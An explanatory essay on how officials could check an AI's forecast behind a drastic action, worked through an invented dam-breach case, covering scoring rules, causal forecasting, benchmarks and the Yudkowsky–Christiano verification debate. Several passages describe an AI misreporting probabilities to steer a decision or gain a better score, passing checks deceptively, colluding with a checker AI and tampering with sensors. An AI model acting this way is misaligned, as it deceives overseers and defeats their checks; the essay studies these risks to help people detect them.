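# How to check the forecasts behind a drastic action proposed by an AI

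## When an AI advises something drastic because of what it predicts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability attached. Governments and companies often act on forecasts, and they normally ask experts to check the reasoning before taking an expensive step they cannot undo. But an AI system may recommend a drastic action, one that is very costly and hard or impossible to reverse, because of a prediction whose reasoning no expert can follow. The people responsible then have to judge the prediction by the system's past forecasts, smaller predictions that come due sooner, the answers of other systems, and any signs of whether the system is reporting what it actually predicts.

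In an invented example, an AI system advises a government to breach a large dam at once. It predicts a 60% chance that the dam will collapse within 18 months if it is left alone, and a 10% chance if engineers breach it, because the work itself may start a collapse. Breaching the dam would cost $10 billion, and a collapse would cost $30 billion. The government could instead lower the water behind the dam for $2 billion, which would cut the risk to 45% if the forecast is sound. The dam's engineers have read the system's explanation and understand many of the steps, but they cannot work out why those steps lead to 60% rather than 6%.

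A simple rule of rejecting any advice the engineers cannot follow would not be safe, because if the forecast is sound, doing nothing means a better-than-even chance of a 30-billion-dollar disaster. Acting on the advice is also risky, because if the forecast is badly wrong, the government will spend 10 billion dollars to destroy a dam that would have stood.

### Forecasts, probabilities and calibration

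A forecast resolves when it becomes clear whether the predicted event happened. The dam forecast resolves on the day the dam collapses or, if it stands, at the end of the 18 months. A warning that the dam is "at serious risk" never resolves, because it is consistent with both a collapse and 18 months without one.

A single probability forecast is hard to judge, even afterwards. If the system gives the dam a 60% chance of failing and the dam stands, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because it gave that outcome a 40% chance. People can learn much more from a large set of forecasts. Suppose the system has given 60% to each of 200 past events. If about 120 of them happened, its 60% forecasts are calibrated, which means that the stated probability matches how often the events happen. If only 50 happened, the engineers should read "60%" from this system as closer to 25%, provided that the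 dam is the same sort of question as the other 200, which can be hard to establish.

The government cannot wait to see whether the dam forecast comes true, because it has to act within the same 18 months that the forecast covers. If it breaches the dam, nobody will see what the untouched dam would have done. Any check the government completes before deciding therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

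### Three ways the advice can be bad

Suppose the government breaches the dam and comes to regret it. One possibility is that the system reported what it actually predicted, but the prediction was wrong. Perhaps most of the dams in its training data were earth dams and this one is concrete, so it estimated a 5% risk as 60%.

The forecast may instead have been misleading, meaning that the reported number differs from what the system itself predicts. Here, the system's own estimate is 5%, but it reports 60% to the government. This could happen without any plot if training rewarded alarming answers over reassuring ones. It could also happen if the system had a goal that the breach would serve.

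Advice can also be bad when the forecast is accurate and honestly reported. Even if the dam is likely to collapse and breaching it would reduce the risk, the plan may serve aims that people would reject. The system may put no weight on the farms that draw water from the reservoir, or it may favour the breach because of some effect that nobody thought to ask about.

Checking forecasts helps with the first two faults, error and deceit. Evidence about the dam can show that a number is wrong in either case, though finding out which fault caused it takes more work. The evidence can't settle whether the plan's aims are acceptable. To help judge the aims, the government can ask for more forecasts, such as how many farms would lose their water, and check those too. But someone has to think of the question first, and people still have to decide which losses they are willing to accept.

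Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason to expect these faults to develop differently as AI improves. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he observes that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs. When a system predicts badly, its developers can measure the errors, and training on them corrects whatever produced them. Wrong aims are not corrected this way, because a system can do what its developers want in every case they test and pursue something else in other cases without ever making a prediction error that reveals it. If Yudkowsky is right, better systems will make fewer mistaken forecasts, but that improvement will not make them more candid or their aims more acceptable, so even an excellent forecasting record, though good evidence of skill, would be rather poor evidence of honesty.

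If the engineers catch the system misreporting its prediction, they have reason to distrust its aims as well. But an honest report doesn't show that its aims are good, since a system with bad aims has no need to lie when the truth already supports the plan it favours.

### The dispute over whether such checking is possible

Yudkowsky's essay also contains one of the bluntest arguments against the idea that people can check an AI's forecasts. It holds that people cannot inspect the output of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most fields, and determine whether the consequences will be good. A system smarter than its overseers searches through options that they never consider, so they cannot retrace its search. The consequences of its output also depend on the real world, which nobody fully understands. And the plan is valuable because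 the system has worked out something that people did not know. If they could trace every effect of the plan in advance, Yudkowsky argues, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study it for years without understanding why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they have not discovered. Similarly, the dam's engineers may have a full explanation and not understand it, because it depends on some regularity in how old concrete behaves that no engineer has yet described.

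Yudkowsky argues that a system that understands its own situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, and can hide even how capable it is. People then cannot rely on its behaviour to settle any question it might want to mislead them about.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems able to design nanotechnology, and what he calls pivotal acts, which are large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. A system that forecasts dam failures well may be far less capable. He thinks people could in principle solve the problems he lists if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he worries about the first attempt at which failure is fatal. Losing a dam is far less serious, but the government also can't learn from a first attempt and then breach the same dam again.

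Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied later the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim that people could not verify such proposals probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He points to ordinary research and development, where he finds verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, a middling computer scientist can recognise an important paper without being able to write one. Confirming that general relativity fits the observations is far easier than inventing it was. A buyer can check whether a computer chip is fast by running programs on it.

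Christiano also doubts that AI systems will soon know a great deal that people do not. He thinks it plausible that they will transform the world through speed and low cost well before they understand most of it better than people do. If so, the engineers might struggle to check the dam forecast because it has too many steps for a few people to go through in the time they have. That problem would be much easier to solve than one caused by the forecast relying on undiscovered physics.

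The engineers can also use another AI to help check the forecast. Christiano suggests that developers can train an AI to raise compelling objections to the proposals of other AIs. Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, makes the same case with computer code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second model points out a possible bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been. Similarly, an engineer who would never have spotted the weak step in the dam forecast might confirm it in an afternoon if another AI pointed it out.

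Yudkowsky expects such arrangements to fail once the systems can reason about each other's code. Two systems with different goals could then make a deal in which the checker lets a bad design through and the designer shares the gains. Christiano answers that the arrangement need not depend on the systems' goals, because developers can keep selecting in training until they have a system that raises good objections. He adds that early systems will probably be too messy to gain any special insight from each other's code, and will have to judge one another by behaviour, as people do.

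The examples of easy checking so far have mostly involved work by people who were trying to get it right, and errors survive even there. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. An adversary can deliberately hide a flaw where checkers are least likely to look. On the other hand, it is probably harder to make a chip that passes every test but doesn't work than to make one that works, and a single good argument is enough to expose the fake. For the dam, the two men's most important disagreement is over whether checking stays easier than producing when the producer wants to deceive.

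Yudkowsky has since granted that checking is easier in most fields. He says this is because people can either try the thing and see whether it works, or go through a checklist of what they already know makes an answer good. A drastic action largely rules out trial and error, but people can still use a checklist. Engineers know a fair amount about what precedes a collapse, even if the system's reasoning goes beyond what they know.

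In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano concedes some difficulties that he takes as seriously as any of Yudkowsky's. One is that an AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering even after a very long examination. Another is that many bad actions have no consequences that people could understand until many years later. The first would matter a great deal if the system had any control over the dam's gauges, and the engineers would do well to take some readings with instruments it cannot reach. The second applies more to the breach than to the forecast, because anyone could see whether the dam had collapsed within 18 months, while the effects of draining the valley might take decades to show.

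The argument has continued since 2022. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* offers a best guess that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, and that this belief explains most of the difference between his view of AI and the writer's. In a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Yudkowsky again asked how people who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones could come to trust an AI's reports. He accepts that people who can verify that a problem has been solved can go some way towards training a system to solve it, but he expects that when they cannot, training will find the flaws in the verifiers. He imagines an organisation that holds an essay contest about its own errors, with judges who keep awarding the prize to whoever reassures them, and asks how a system that learns from their verdicts could come to know better than they do.

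He was told that developers could move in small steps, with each system helping to build and vet a slightly more capable one. That works only if none of the systems is faking good behaviour, and the reply conceded that detecting such fakery is the main problem left for people to solve. Forecasting raises a similar problem. Developers can train a system by rewarding accuracy on thousands of questions that resolve quickly, such as next week's water level, but they still need some reason to believe that its skill and candour carry over to predicting a collapse 18 months away.

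### What each side would expect from the checks

Neither Yudkowsky's essay nor Christiano's is about forecasting, so we can only infer what they would expect in the case of the dam. The engineers have one advantage over the checkers in those essays' examples. Yudkowsky's claim is about all the consequences of a plan, while the forecast is a single yes-or-no claim about one structure within a fixed period, so the forecast must be easier to check than the plan.

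Suppose the government runs every check it can. It has the system state its forecast in exact wording, derives smaller predictions that resolve within weeks, tests whether the system's answers are consistent, and scores its past forecasts. It looks for signs that the system is reporting something other than what it predicts, has two AIs argue the case before a judge, and asks models from other developers the same question. In Yudkowsky's view, a very capable deceptive system would pass nearly all of these checks. It would answer accurately on every question that resolves soon, keep its answers consistent, and give a false number only for the dam. The more persuasive side would win the debate, and the other models may have their own reasons to agree.

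Christiano's position suggests a different result, because a false estimate of 60% has to be consistent with many other claims about the dam, some of which the engineers can test. A rival system with a strong incentive to find an inconsistency should often find one, and the engineers can then confirm it for themselves.

The two views have nearly the same implications when a check fails. If the smaller predictions turn out wrong, or the answers contradict one another, the government has reason to hold off on the action, whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. If every check passes, Christiano could count that as substantial support for the forecast, but the more capable the system was, the less weight Yudkowsky would give the result.

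Researchers could partly test these checks by instructing an AI to falsify some of the forecasts in a batch, then counting how many of the false ones engineers catch when they apply the checks. Yudkowsky would object that some problems appear only in stronger systems, so a good result with a weak system might not hold for a stronger one. Christiano expects developers to train systems continuously as their abilities grow, and thinks people can study deception before it becomes dangerous.

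Both essays rest on argument and general experience, and neither reports an experiment of this kind. Christiano's expectation seems more reasonable for a system that understands dams somewhat better than the engineers do, because the claim is narrow and the engineers have relevant knowledge. It becomes harder to defend as the gap in ability widens, particularly if the system can influence the evidence the engineers rely on.

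## Writing the forecast down: what happens with the action and without it

Before anyone can check the prediction behind the advice to breach the dam, the engineers have to write it down precisely enough that events could prove it wrong. The advice compares three futures, and each needs its own row in a table. The probabilities below, from the earlier example, and the rules for settling them are invented.

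| Option | Outcome | Probability | Date | How the row resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dam alone, with the water at its present level and only routine maintenance | Collapse | 60% | Within 18 months of the forecast | Yes if the dam inspectorate records an uncontrolled release of water through a break in the dam; no if the date passes without one |
| Lower the water | Collapse | 45% | Within 18 months of the forecast | The same rule; planned releases through the gates do not count |
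| Breach the dam | Collapse | 10% | Within 18 months of the forecast | Yes if the inspectorate records a flow above the limit in the engineers' published plan; no if the date passes without one |

The 18 months run from the same day in every row, so a collapse that comes while crews are still lowering the water counts against lowering it. The rule for breaching uses a flow limit published beforehand. Without one, an official could later describe a successful breach as a collapse, or a botched one as a success, because any breach ends with the dam broken and the water gone. The inspectorate applies the rules because the AI and the department that ordered the work both have an interest in the result.

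"Leave the dam alone" is also ambiguous. The 60% in the table is the risk if nobody intervenes, whatever happens. But if cracks widen in the sixth month, the engineers are unlikely to do nothing. The risk might be much lower if they leave the dam alone now but drain the reservoir at the first sign of an emergency. That is closer to what would happen if the government rejected the advice, so the government should ask the system for that estimate as well.

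### Conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

Each row is supposed to give the effect of choosing an option, which takes a causal forecast, but a system can easily give a conditional forecast instead without anyone noticing. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens, while a causal forecast is the probability of the outcome if someone brings that event about. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, write these as P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)), where Y is the outcome, X is the action, and "do" means that someone sets X from outside instead of merely observing it.

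The two can differ a great deal. Suppose we have records of 1,200 old dams, 200 of them already failing and 1,000 healthy. Owners mostly breach the failing ones, and breaching halves the risk of collapse for both kinds.

| Condition of the dam | Breached | Of those, collapsed | Left alone | Of those, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 150 | 30 (20%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Healthy | 50 | 1 (2%) | 950 | 38 (4%) |
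| All | 200 | 31 (15.5%) | 1,000 | 58 (5.8%) |

A system that learned only the overall rates would predict a 15.5% chance of collapse for a breached dam and 5.8% for one left alone. Both numbers are correct conditional forecasts, but they would badly mislead an owner deciding what to do, because they make breaching look almost three times as dangerous as doing nothing when it actually halves the danger. If the owners had left all 1,200 dams alone, 10% would have collapsed, and if they had breached them all, 5% would have. The rates mislead because the state of the dam affects both whether the owner breaches it and whether it collapses, which statisticians call confounding.

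In a 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of someone who wants to know whether electing Democrats harms the American economy. That person might ask for the chance of a bad economy in 2027 if Democrats win in 2026. But voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may simply stay bad. The forecast could therefore be perfectly accurate without showing how the Democrats would affect the economy.

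The same confusion can distort a forecast about a single dam. If the engineers ask how likely a collapse is "if the government breaches the dam", the system may treat the breach as a sign that inspectors found something alarming, and raise its estimate. If they ask about leaving the dam alone, it may treat the government's inaction as a sign that the inspectors were reassured, and lower its estimate. Both mistakes make breaching look worse than it is. Confounding can also make breaching look better than it is, for example if owners breach only the dams that are easy to take down safely.

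One way to ask the causal question is to tell the system to assume that a coin toss will choose the option. A coin toss gives no information about the state of the dam, so under that assumption the conditional and causal forecasts are the same. However, a given model may not actually reason that way. Alexander asked staff at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies the accuracy of human and AI forecasters, about the similar idea of simply instructing a model to answer the causal question instead of the conditional one. They were not enthusiastic.

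They suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the invented records, an analyst who compares failing dams only with other failing dams, and healthy dams only with healthy ones, finds the true effect in both groups. Ten yes-or-no facts about each dam would give 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is far too much work for people, but an AI could do it for a modest fee. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, and nobody has studied how well it works.

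The method fails if an important fact is missing from the list, such as an inspector's worry that was never recorded. It also fails if the list includes something the action changes. Breaching a dam works by removing the water, so comparing only dams with equal water levels after the work would hide the benefit.

Companies that sell forecasts have begun to separate the two questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a customer guide, describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition. For conditions the customer controls, such as which supplier to pick, the guide recommends a different tool, which forecasts the outcome under each choice and treats the question as causal. The guide gives no accuracy results for either tool, but the engineers should at least make sure they are asking for the causal version.

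### The branch that never resolves

After a breach, only the 10% forecast can be checked against what happens, not the 60% forecast that was the reason for breaching. The inspectorate's records would be the same if the system had written 6% or 96% instead of 60%. Lowering the water would also leave the 60% forecast untested.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast observationally correct if it is right for the actions that people might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is also right for the actions they will then certainly not take. Under this definition, which rows can be tested depends on the forecast itself. For example, a system can warn so strongly against leaving the dam alone that people are certain to act, and its forecast for leaving the dam alone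 is then never tested.

### Scoring forecasts that guide a choice

Forecasters normally have a reason to be honest if someone will score them with a proper scoring rule, because they can expect the best score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a system's own estimate is 30%, it can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.30 if it reports 60%.

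This incentive can disappear when the forecast determines which row will resolve. Suppose, ignoring the option of lowering the water, that the system estimates a 30% risk if the government leaves the dam alone and 10% if it breaches the dam. The government will breach only if the reported risk of leaving the dam alone is above 50%. If the system honestly reports 30%, the government leaves the dam alone and the system's expected score is 0.21. If it falsely reports 60%, the government breaches the dam, the 60% forecast never resolves, and only the 10% forecast is scored, with an expected score of 0.09. The false alarm earns the better score even if the system has no preference for destroying the dam, because the outcome is easier to predict once the dam is breached.

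Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision rules and decision markets* (2010) that if the decision maker always takes whichever option looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the forecaster's single best policy. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that experts have no incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody ever tests.

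Markets have the same problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what would follow from each option. The decision maker uses the prices to choose an option, and the organisers cancel the bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. One trader agrees about B but believes that A's chance is 70%. Traders earn money by improving the market's forecast, so if this trader is honest, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse candidate, and the trader collects the reward for being right about A.

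Chen and colleagues found that the decision maker can restore honesty by choosing at random, with some chance of taking every option, and dividing the score for the option taken by the probability of taking it. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions they know are unlikely to be marked, but if every question has some chance of being marked and the less likely ones count for proportionately more, students do best by preparing equally for all of them.

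Suppose the government commits to following the forecasts 99% of the time and taking the other option 1% of the time. The score for the rare option is then multiplied by 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, and the score for the usual one by about 1.01. If the system gives its false 60% for leaving the dam alone, the government breaches with 99% probability and leaves the dam alone with 1% probability. The false number therefore adds 0.01 × 100 × 0.30, or 0.30, to the system's expected score, and the honest 10% for breaching adds 0.09, for a total of 0.39. With an honest report, the expected total would be 0.21 plus 0.09, or 0.30. The probabilities and the weights cancel out, so the system gains nothing by steering the choice and loses by misreporting either row.

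The drawback is a huge penalty on rare occasions. If the 1% case comes up after the false alarm, the system scores 16 if the dam collapses and 36 if it stands, whereas the worst ordinary score is 1. As the chance of taking an option approaches zero, its weight grows without limit. Chen and colleagues point out that in a market that pays its forecasters, the most the organiser could lose also grows without limit. They also concede that their manager would have to risk hiring the slower developer, which they call "simply not credible behavior".

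A commitment to follow a random draw is even less credible for a dam. A 1% chance of a needless $10 billion breach costs $100 million on average, and if the draw called for the breach, the minister would almost certainly ignore it. If the system could predict that, the draw would give it no extra reason to be honest. The government also makes this decision only once, and a single outcome with a weight of 100 would show very little about how good the forecast was.

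The method suits rehearsals on small decisions much better. The same government decides thousands of times a year when to open a sluice or which pump to service first, and a wrong choice does little harm. In 2,000 such decisions, an option with a 1% chance would come up about 20 times, each time filling in a row that would otherwise have stayed blank. Because chance picks the option, these cases also avoid the confounding found in ordinary records. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tested this kind of scoring in simulations where software agents made reports to guide a long series of choices, and used the scores to train the agents. Developers could train a forecasting system in a similar way. But good results in rehearsals would be weaker evidence about its forecasts for the drastic action if the system could tell that decision,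 whose rejected options nobody will test, from a rehearsal.

Chen and colleagues also offer a method without any random choice, in which the decision maker asks one expert for a recommendation and pays according to how well things turn out. With a suitable payment, the expert does best by recommending the option that the decision maker would prefer. For the dam, a recommendation would replace the table, so the engineers would have no probabilities to check. The payment would have to reflect everything the government cares about, including the farms that rely on the reservoir. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to such a payment can reward correct forecasts too, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. But they note that Othman and Sandholm's result still rules out a general guarantee for options that nobody takes.

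### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also alter its own outcome. If the system announces a 60% risk that a dam will fail and the government drains the reservoir in response, the dam will probably stand and the forecast may look wrong. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a predicted rise in Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down. In their simplified case, officials act whenever the forecast is above 50%, and cases surge only if they don't act. No single number can be right, because a high forecast prevents the surge and a low one allows it. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right, and it stays right after everyone has heard it.

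Giving each option its own row solves the problem in the same way, as long as the forecast affects the dam only through the government's choice. But it might affect the dam in other ways. For example, a maintenance crew that hears "60%" may inspect the dam twice as often and seal cracks it would otherwise have left, which would push the real risk of leaving the dam alone below the forecast. The engineers can limit this by writing the maintenance schedule into the row or by not telling the crew the number.

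When a forecast influences its outcome, ordinary scoring can reward a forecaster for reporting a probability it doesn't believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper calls a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the prediction is public. The example has three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, and any of them would be honest.

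As a simpler, invented case, suppose the chance of a run is 20% plus half the probability the newspaper prints. Printing 40% is honest, since the chance then becomes 40%, and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the newspaper prints 0%, the real chance is 20% and the expected score is 0.20, which is better. The AI scores best by giving a number that is wrong by 20 percentage points, because printing it makes the outcome easier to predict.

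Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only an honest report is normally optimal, fails in some cases of this kind. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to honesty, as long as there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences events. They show this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In their simulations with a standard scoring rule, errors larger than 5 to 10% were common. "Collapse or no collapse" has only two outcomes, which is a good reason to keep the dam question in that form rather than ask for one forecast over several kinds of damage. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about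 ordinary scoring and proposes a class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed removing the influence altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. In the mechanism described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a separate device occasionally triggers an erasure after the system has answered, so its users never see the answer. The system earns its reward only in those cases. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), this works because what happens when people do read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the system has nothing to gain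 by making its prediction come true.

That makes the oracle well suited to warnings. People want to use a prediction of disaster to prevent the disaster, whereas a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have a reason to prefer ones that come true. But this oracle would mainly fill in the row for leaving the dam alone, because a government that never saw the forecast would probably not breach the dam. The erasures also have to be real, so the government would occasionally have to go without a warning and let events take their course, which it could accept for a pump but not for the dam.

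### How well AI systems predict the effects of actions

AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, but they have done less well on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested models on conditional questions about a year before his post and found that they did significantly worse. The models did not seem to fully understand this type of question. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought that current models were still behind top superforecasters, who have some of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments. He gives no figures, and FRI was still building a test to measure the gap.

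Causal forecasts are harder to test, because in the real world we can see what happens with the action or without it, but not both. To get around this, FRI uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, then continue it both with and without a single change, so they can check the forecasts in both rows of the table.

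Lee and colleagues gave models a written report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. In two small trials, they switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models tested came closer to the true outcome, on average, when told about the change, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

They also tried a placebo on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, by adding an "if" clause that changed nothing. Its Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. They take this as a sign that the model was reacting to the content of the change and not merely to the word "if", which is fair, but in this trial the reaction made its forecasts worse. They describe these trials as demonstrations,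 not as a full test of causal forecasting.

The game has also exposed a weakness that matters when forecasting what happens if the dam is left alone. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study using the same game, argues in its subtitle that more capable models "make worse forecasts when it matters most". Lee and colleagues cite its finding that, at the longest time horizons, about half of civilisations' treasuries fell below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. In the game, wars and conquests can suddenly end a long period of growth. The collapse of a dam that has stood for decades would be a similar break, and a model that mostly extends trends could badly underestimate the risk.

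The clearest evidence so far comes from *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study using the same game. It tested eleven models on eleven kinds of change, and compared each altered game with an unaltered copy and a placebo version. In the study's main setting, ten of the eleven models did better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would go up or down, but they were poor at predicting by how much. On a scale where 0 means predicting no effect and 1 means getting every effect exactly right, all eleven scored below 0. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at −0.08, and nine models were below −0.3. Chance events in the game can't explain the negative scores, because a model could have scored 0 by ignoring the change. Most models overreacted, moving their forecasts about as much for placebo changes as for real ones. Even when the models got the direction right, between 17% and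 35% of their predictions were more than twice the true effect.

GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities when nobody interfered, but it scored only about half as well as Claude Opus 5 at forecasting the direction of an action's effects. Background knowledge helped. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its score for the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and it became much better at ignoring placebos. The dam's engineers could similarly give the system their structural models and the records of past breaches, and see whether its numbers change.

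A strategy game is very different from a real dam. The game's civilisations follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill in such a world may not carry over to one with adaptive opponents. That warning doesn't apply to a dam, which doesn't adapt, but models may also have seen far fewer examples of breached dams than of strategy games. Alexander defends using the game on the plausible but unproven grounds that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in both settings, even though the real world is harder to predict overall.

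If the pattern carries over, the engineers can trust the claim that breaching reduces the risk more than the claim that it reduces it by 50 percentage points. But the decision depends on the size of the reduction. If the true reduction were only 25 points, breaching would cost $10 billion and prevent an average loss of $7.5 billion. The engineers can at least run their own placebo test by asking for the risk of collapse if the government repaints the control building and does nothing else. If the answer differs much from 60%, they will know that the system's forecasts change even when nothing relevant has changed.

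## Splitting the forecast into parts that can be checked soon

The government has to decide before the 60% forecast resolves, but a dam heading for collapse should behave differently from a healthy one well before it breaks. If the system is right about how the dam will fail, it should also be able to predict what the instruments will show over the next few weeks. These sub-forecasts resolve soon enough to affect the decision.

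### From one long forecast to several short ones

The engineers start by asking the system how the collapse would happen, step by step. They need only enough detail about each step to identify an instrument reading they would expect if it were under way, and they don't have to follow the reasoning behind it. In the invented example, the system describes four steps, and the engineers find readings for the first three.

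| Step towards collapse | Resolves yes if, two months from now |
|---|---|
| Water seeps under the dam and pushes up on its base | The gauges under the base show an average pressure at least 10% above today's |
| The pressure widens an old crack | The crack is at least 0.5 mm wider than today |
| The weakened base lets the dam lean downstream | The top of the dam has moved at least 3 mm downstream |
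| The dam slides on its base and breaks | No early reading |

The rules should also cover routine problems, such as a broken gauge. As with the main forecast, the dam inspectorate takes the readings and applies the rules.

The AI can suggest which readings should count, since it may identify warning signs that no engineer would think of, but an engineer who doubts the forecast should add others and make the final selection. The AI then gives a probability for each reading before anyone takes it. Separately, the engineers draw on old records to estimate how likely each reading would be if the forecast were mistaken. If the crack widened by 0.5 mm in half of all comparable two-month periods, they should expect it to do so about half the time even if the dam is in no danger.

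### What three correct readings are worth

Suppose each of the three readings has a 90% chance of coming true if the forecast is sound and a 50% chance if it is mistaken. A correct reading is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, times as likely if the forecast is sound, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If the engineers begin undecided, their odds that the forecast is sound are 1 to 1. Each correct reading multiplies those odds by 1.8, so after three they are 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 5.8 to 1, which is an 85% chance that the forecast is sound.

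A wrong reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, so it changes the estimate much more than a correct one does. After two correct readings and one wrong one, the chance that the forecast is sound is 39%, lower than the engineers' starting estimate.

The 85% is the chance that the forecast is sound, not the chance that the dam will collapse. Even if the forecast is sound, the dam has a 40% chance of standing. The 85% also depends heavily on the initial estimate. An engineer who started with a 20% chance that the forecast was sound would reach only 59% after the same three readings.

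The engineers can multiply the ratios only if the readings are independent, meaning that once we know whether the forecast is sound, knowing one reading doesn't help us predict the others. Suppose heavy rain raises the reservoir for a few weeks. The extra water increases the pressure under the base, opens the crack and pushes the top of the dam downstream. If all three readings result from the same rainfall, the engineers should count them as one and multiply by 1.8 only once, which gives a 64% chance that the forecast is sound. They could reduce this problem by comparing each reading with past readings at the same water level, so that rain alone would not make the predictions come true.

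### Choosing the questions that would change the forecast

The engineers will probably think of more readings than they can follow, so they need a way to rank them. For each reading, they can work out how far each of the two possible answers would shift their opinion, then average the two shifts, weighted by how likely each answer is. The table shows this calculation for three invented readings, starting from even odds.

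| Candidate event | Chance if the forecast is sound | Chance if it is mistaken | Chance the forecast is sound if the event happens | Chance the forecast is sound if it doesn't | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack widens by 0.5 mm | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% | 20 points |
| Seepage increases in the spring rains | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% | 2.5 points |
| Top of the dam moves 5 cm | 2% | 0.1% | 95% | 49.5% | 1 point |

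The engineers would learn almost nothing by waiting two months for a movement of 5 cm. It would be the most dramatic evidence of the three, but it is very unlikely to happen in that time.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate version of this method at the Forecasting Research Institute. Their main question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, mostly in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the risk of extinction and then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. A separate team then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact resolution rules, because experts in a subject are not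 necessarily good at writing such rules.

Eight superforecasters rated the questions, spending about a minute on each, and then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of extinction if the event happened. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate, for each question, what share of a person's uncertainty about extinction learning its answer could be expected to remove.

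They compared the results with popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025, meaning a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). Among questions with later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The sites' questions were also fairly easy to beat, because they had not been chosen to be informative about extinction.

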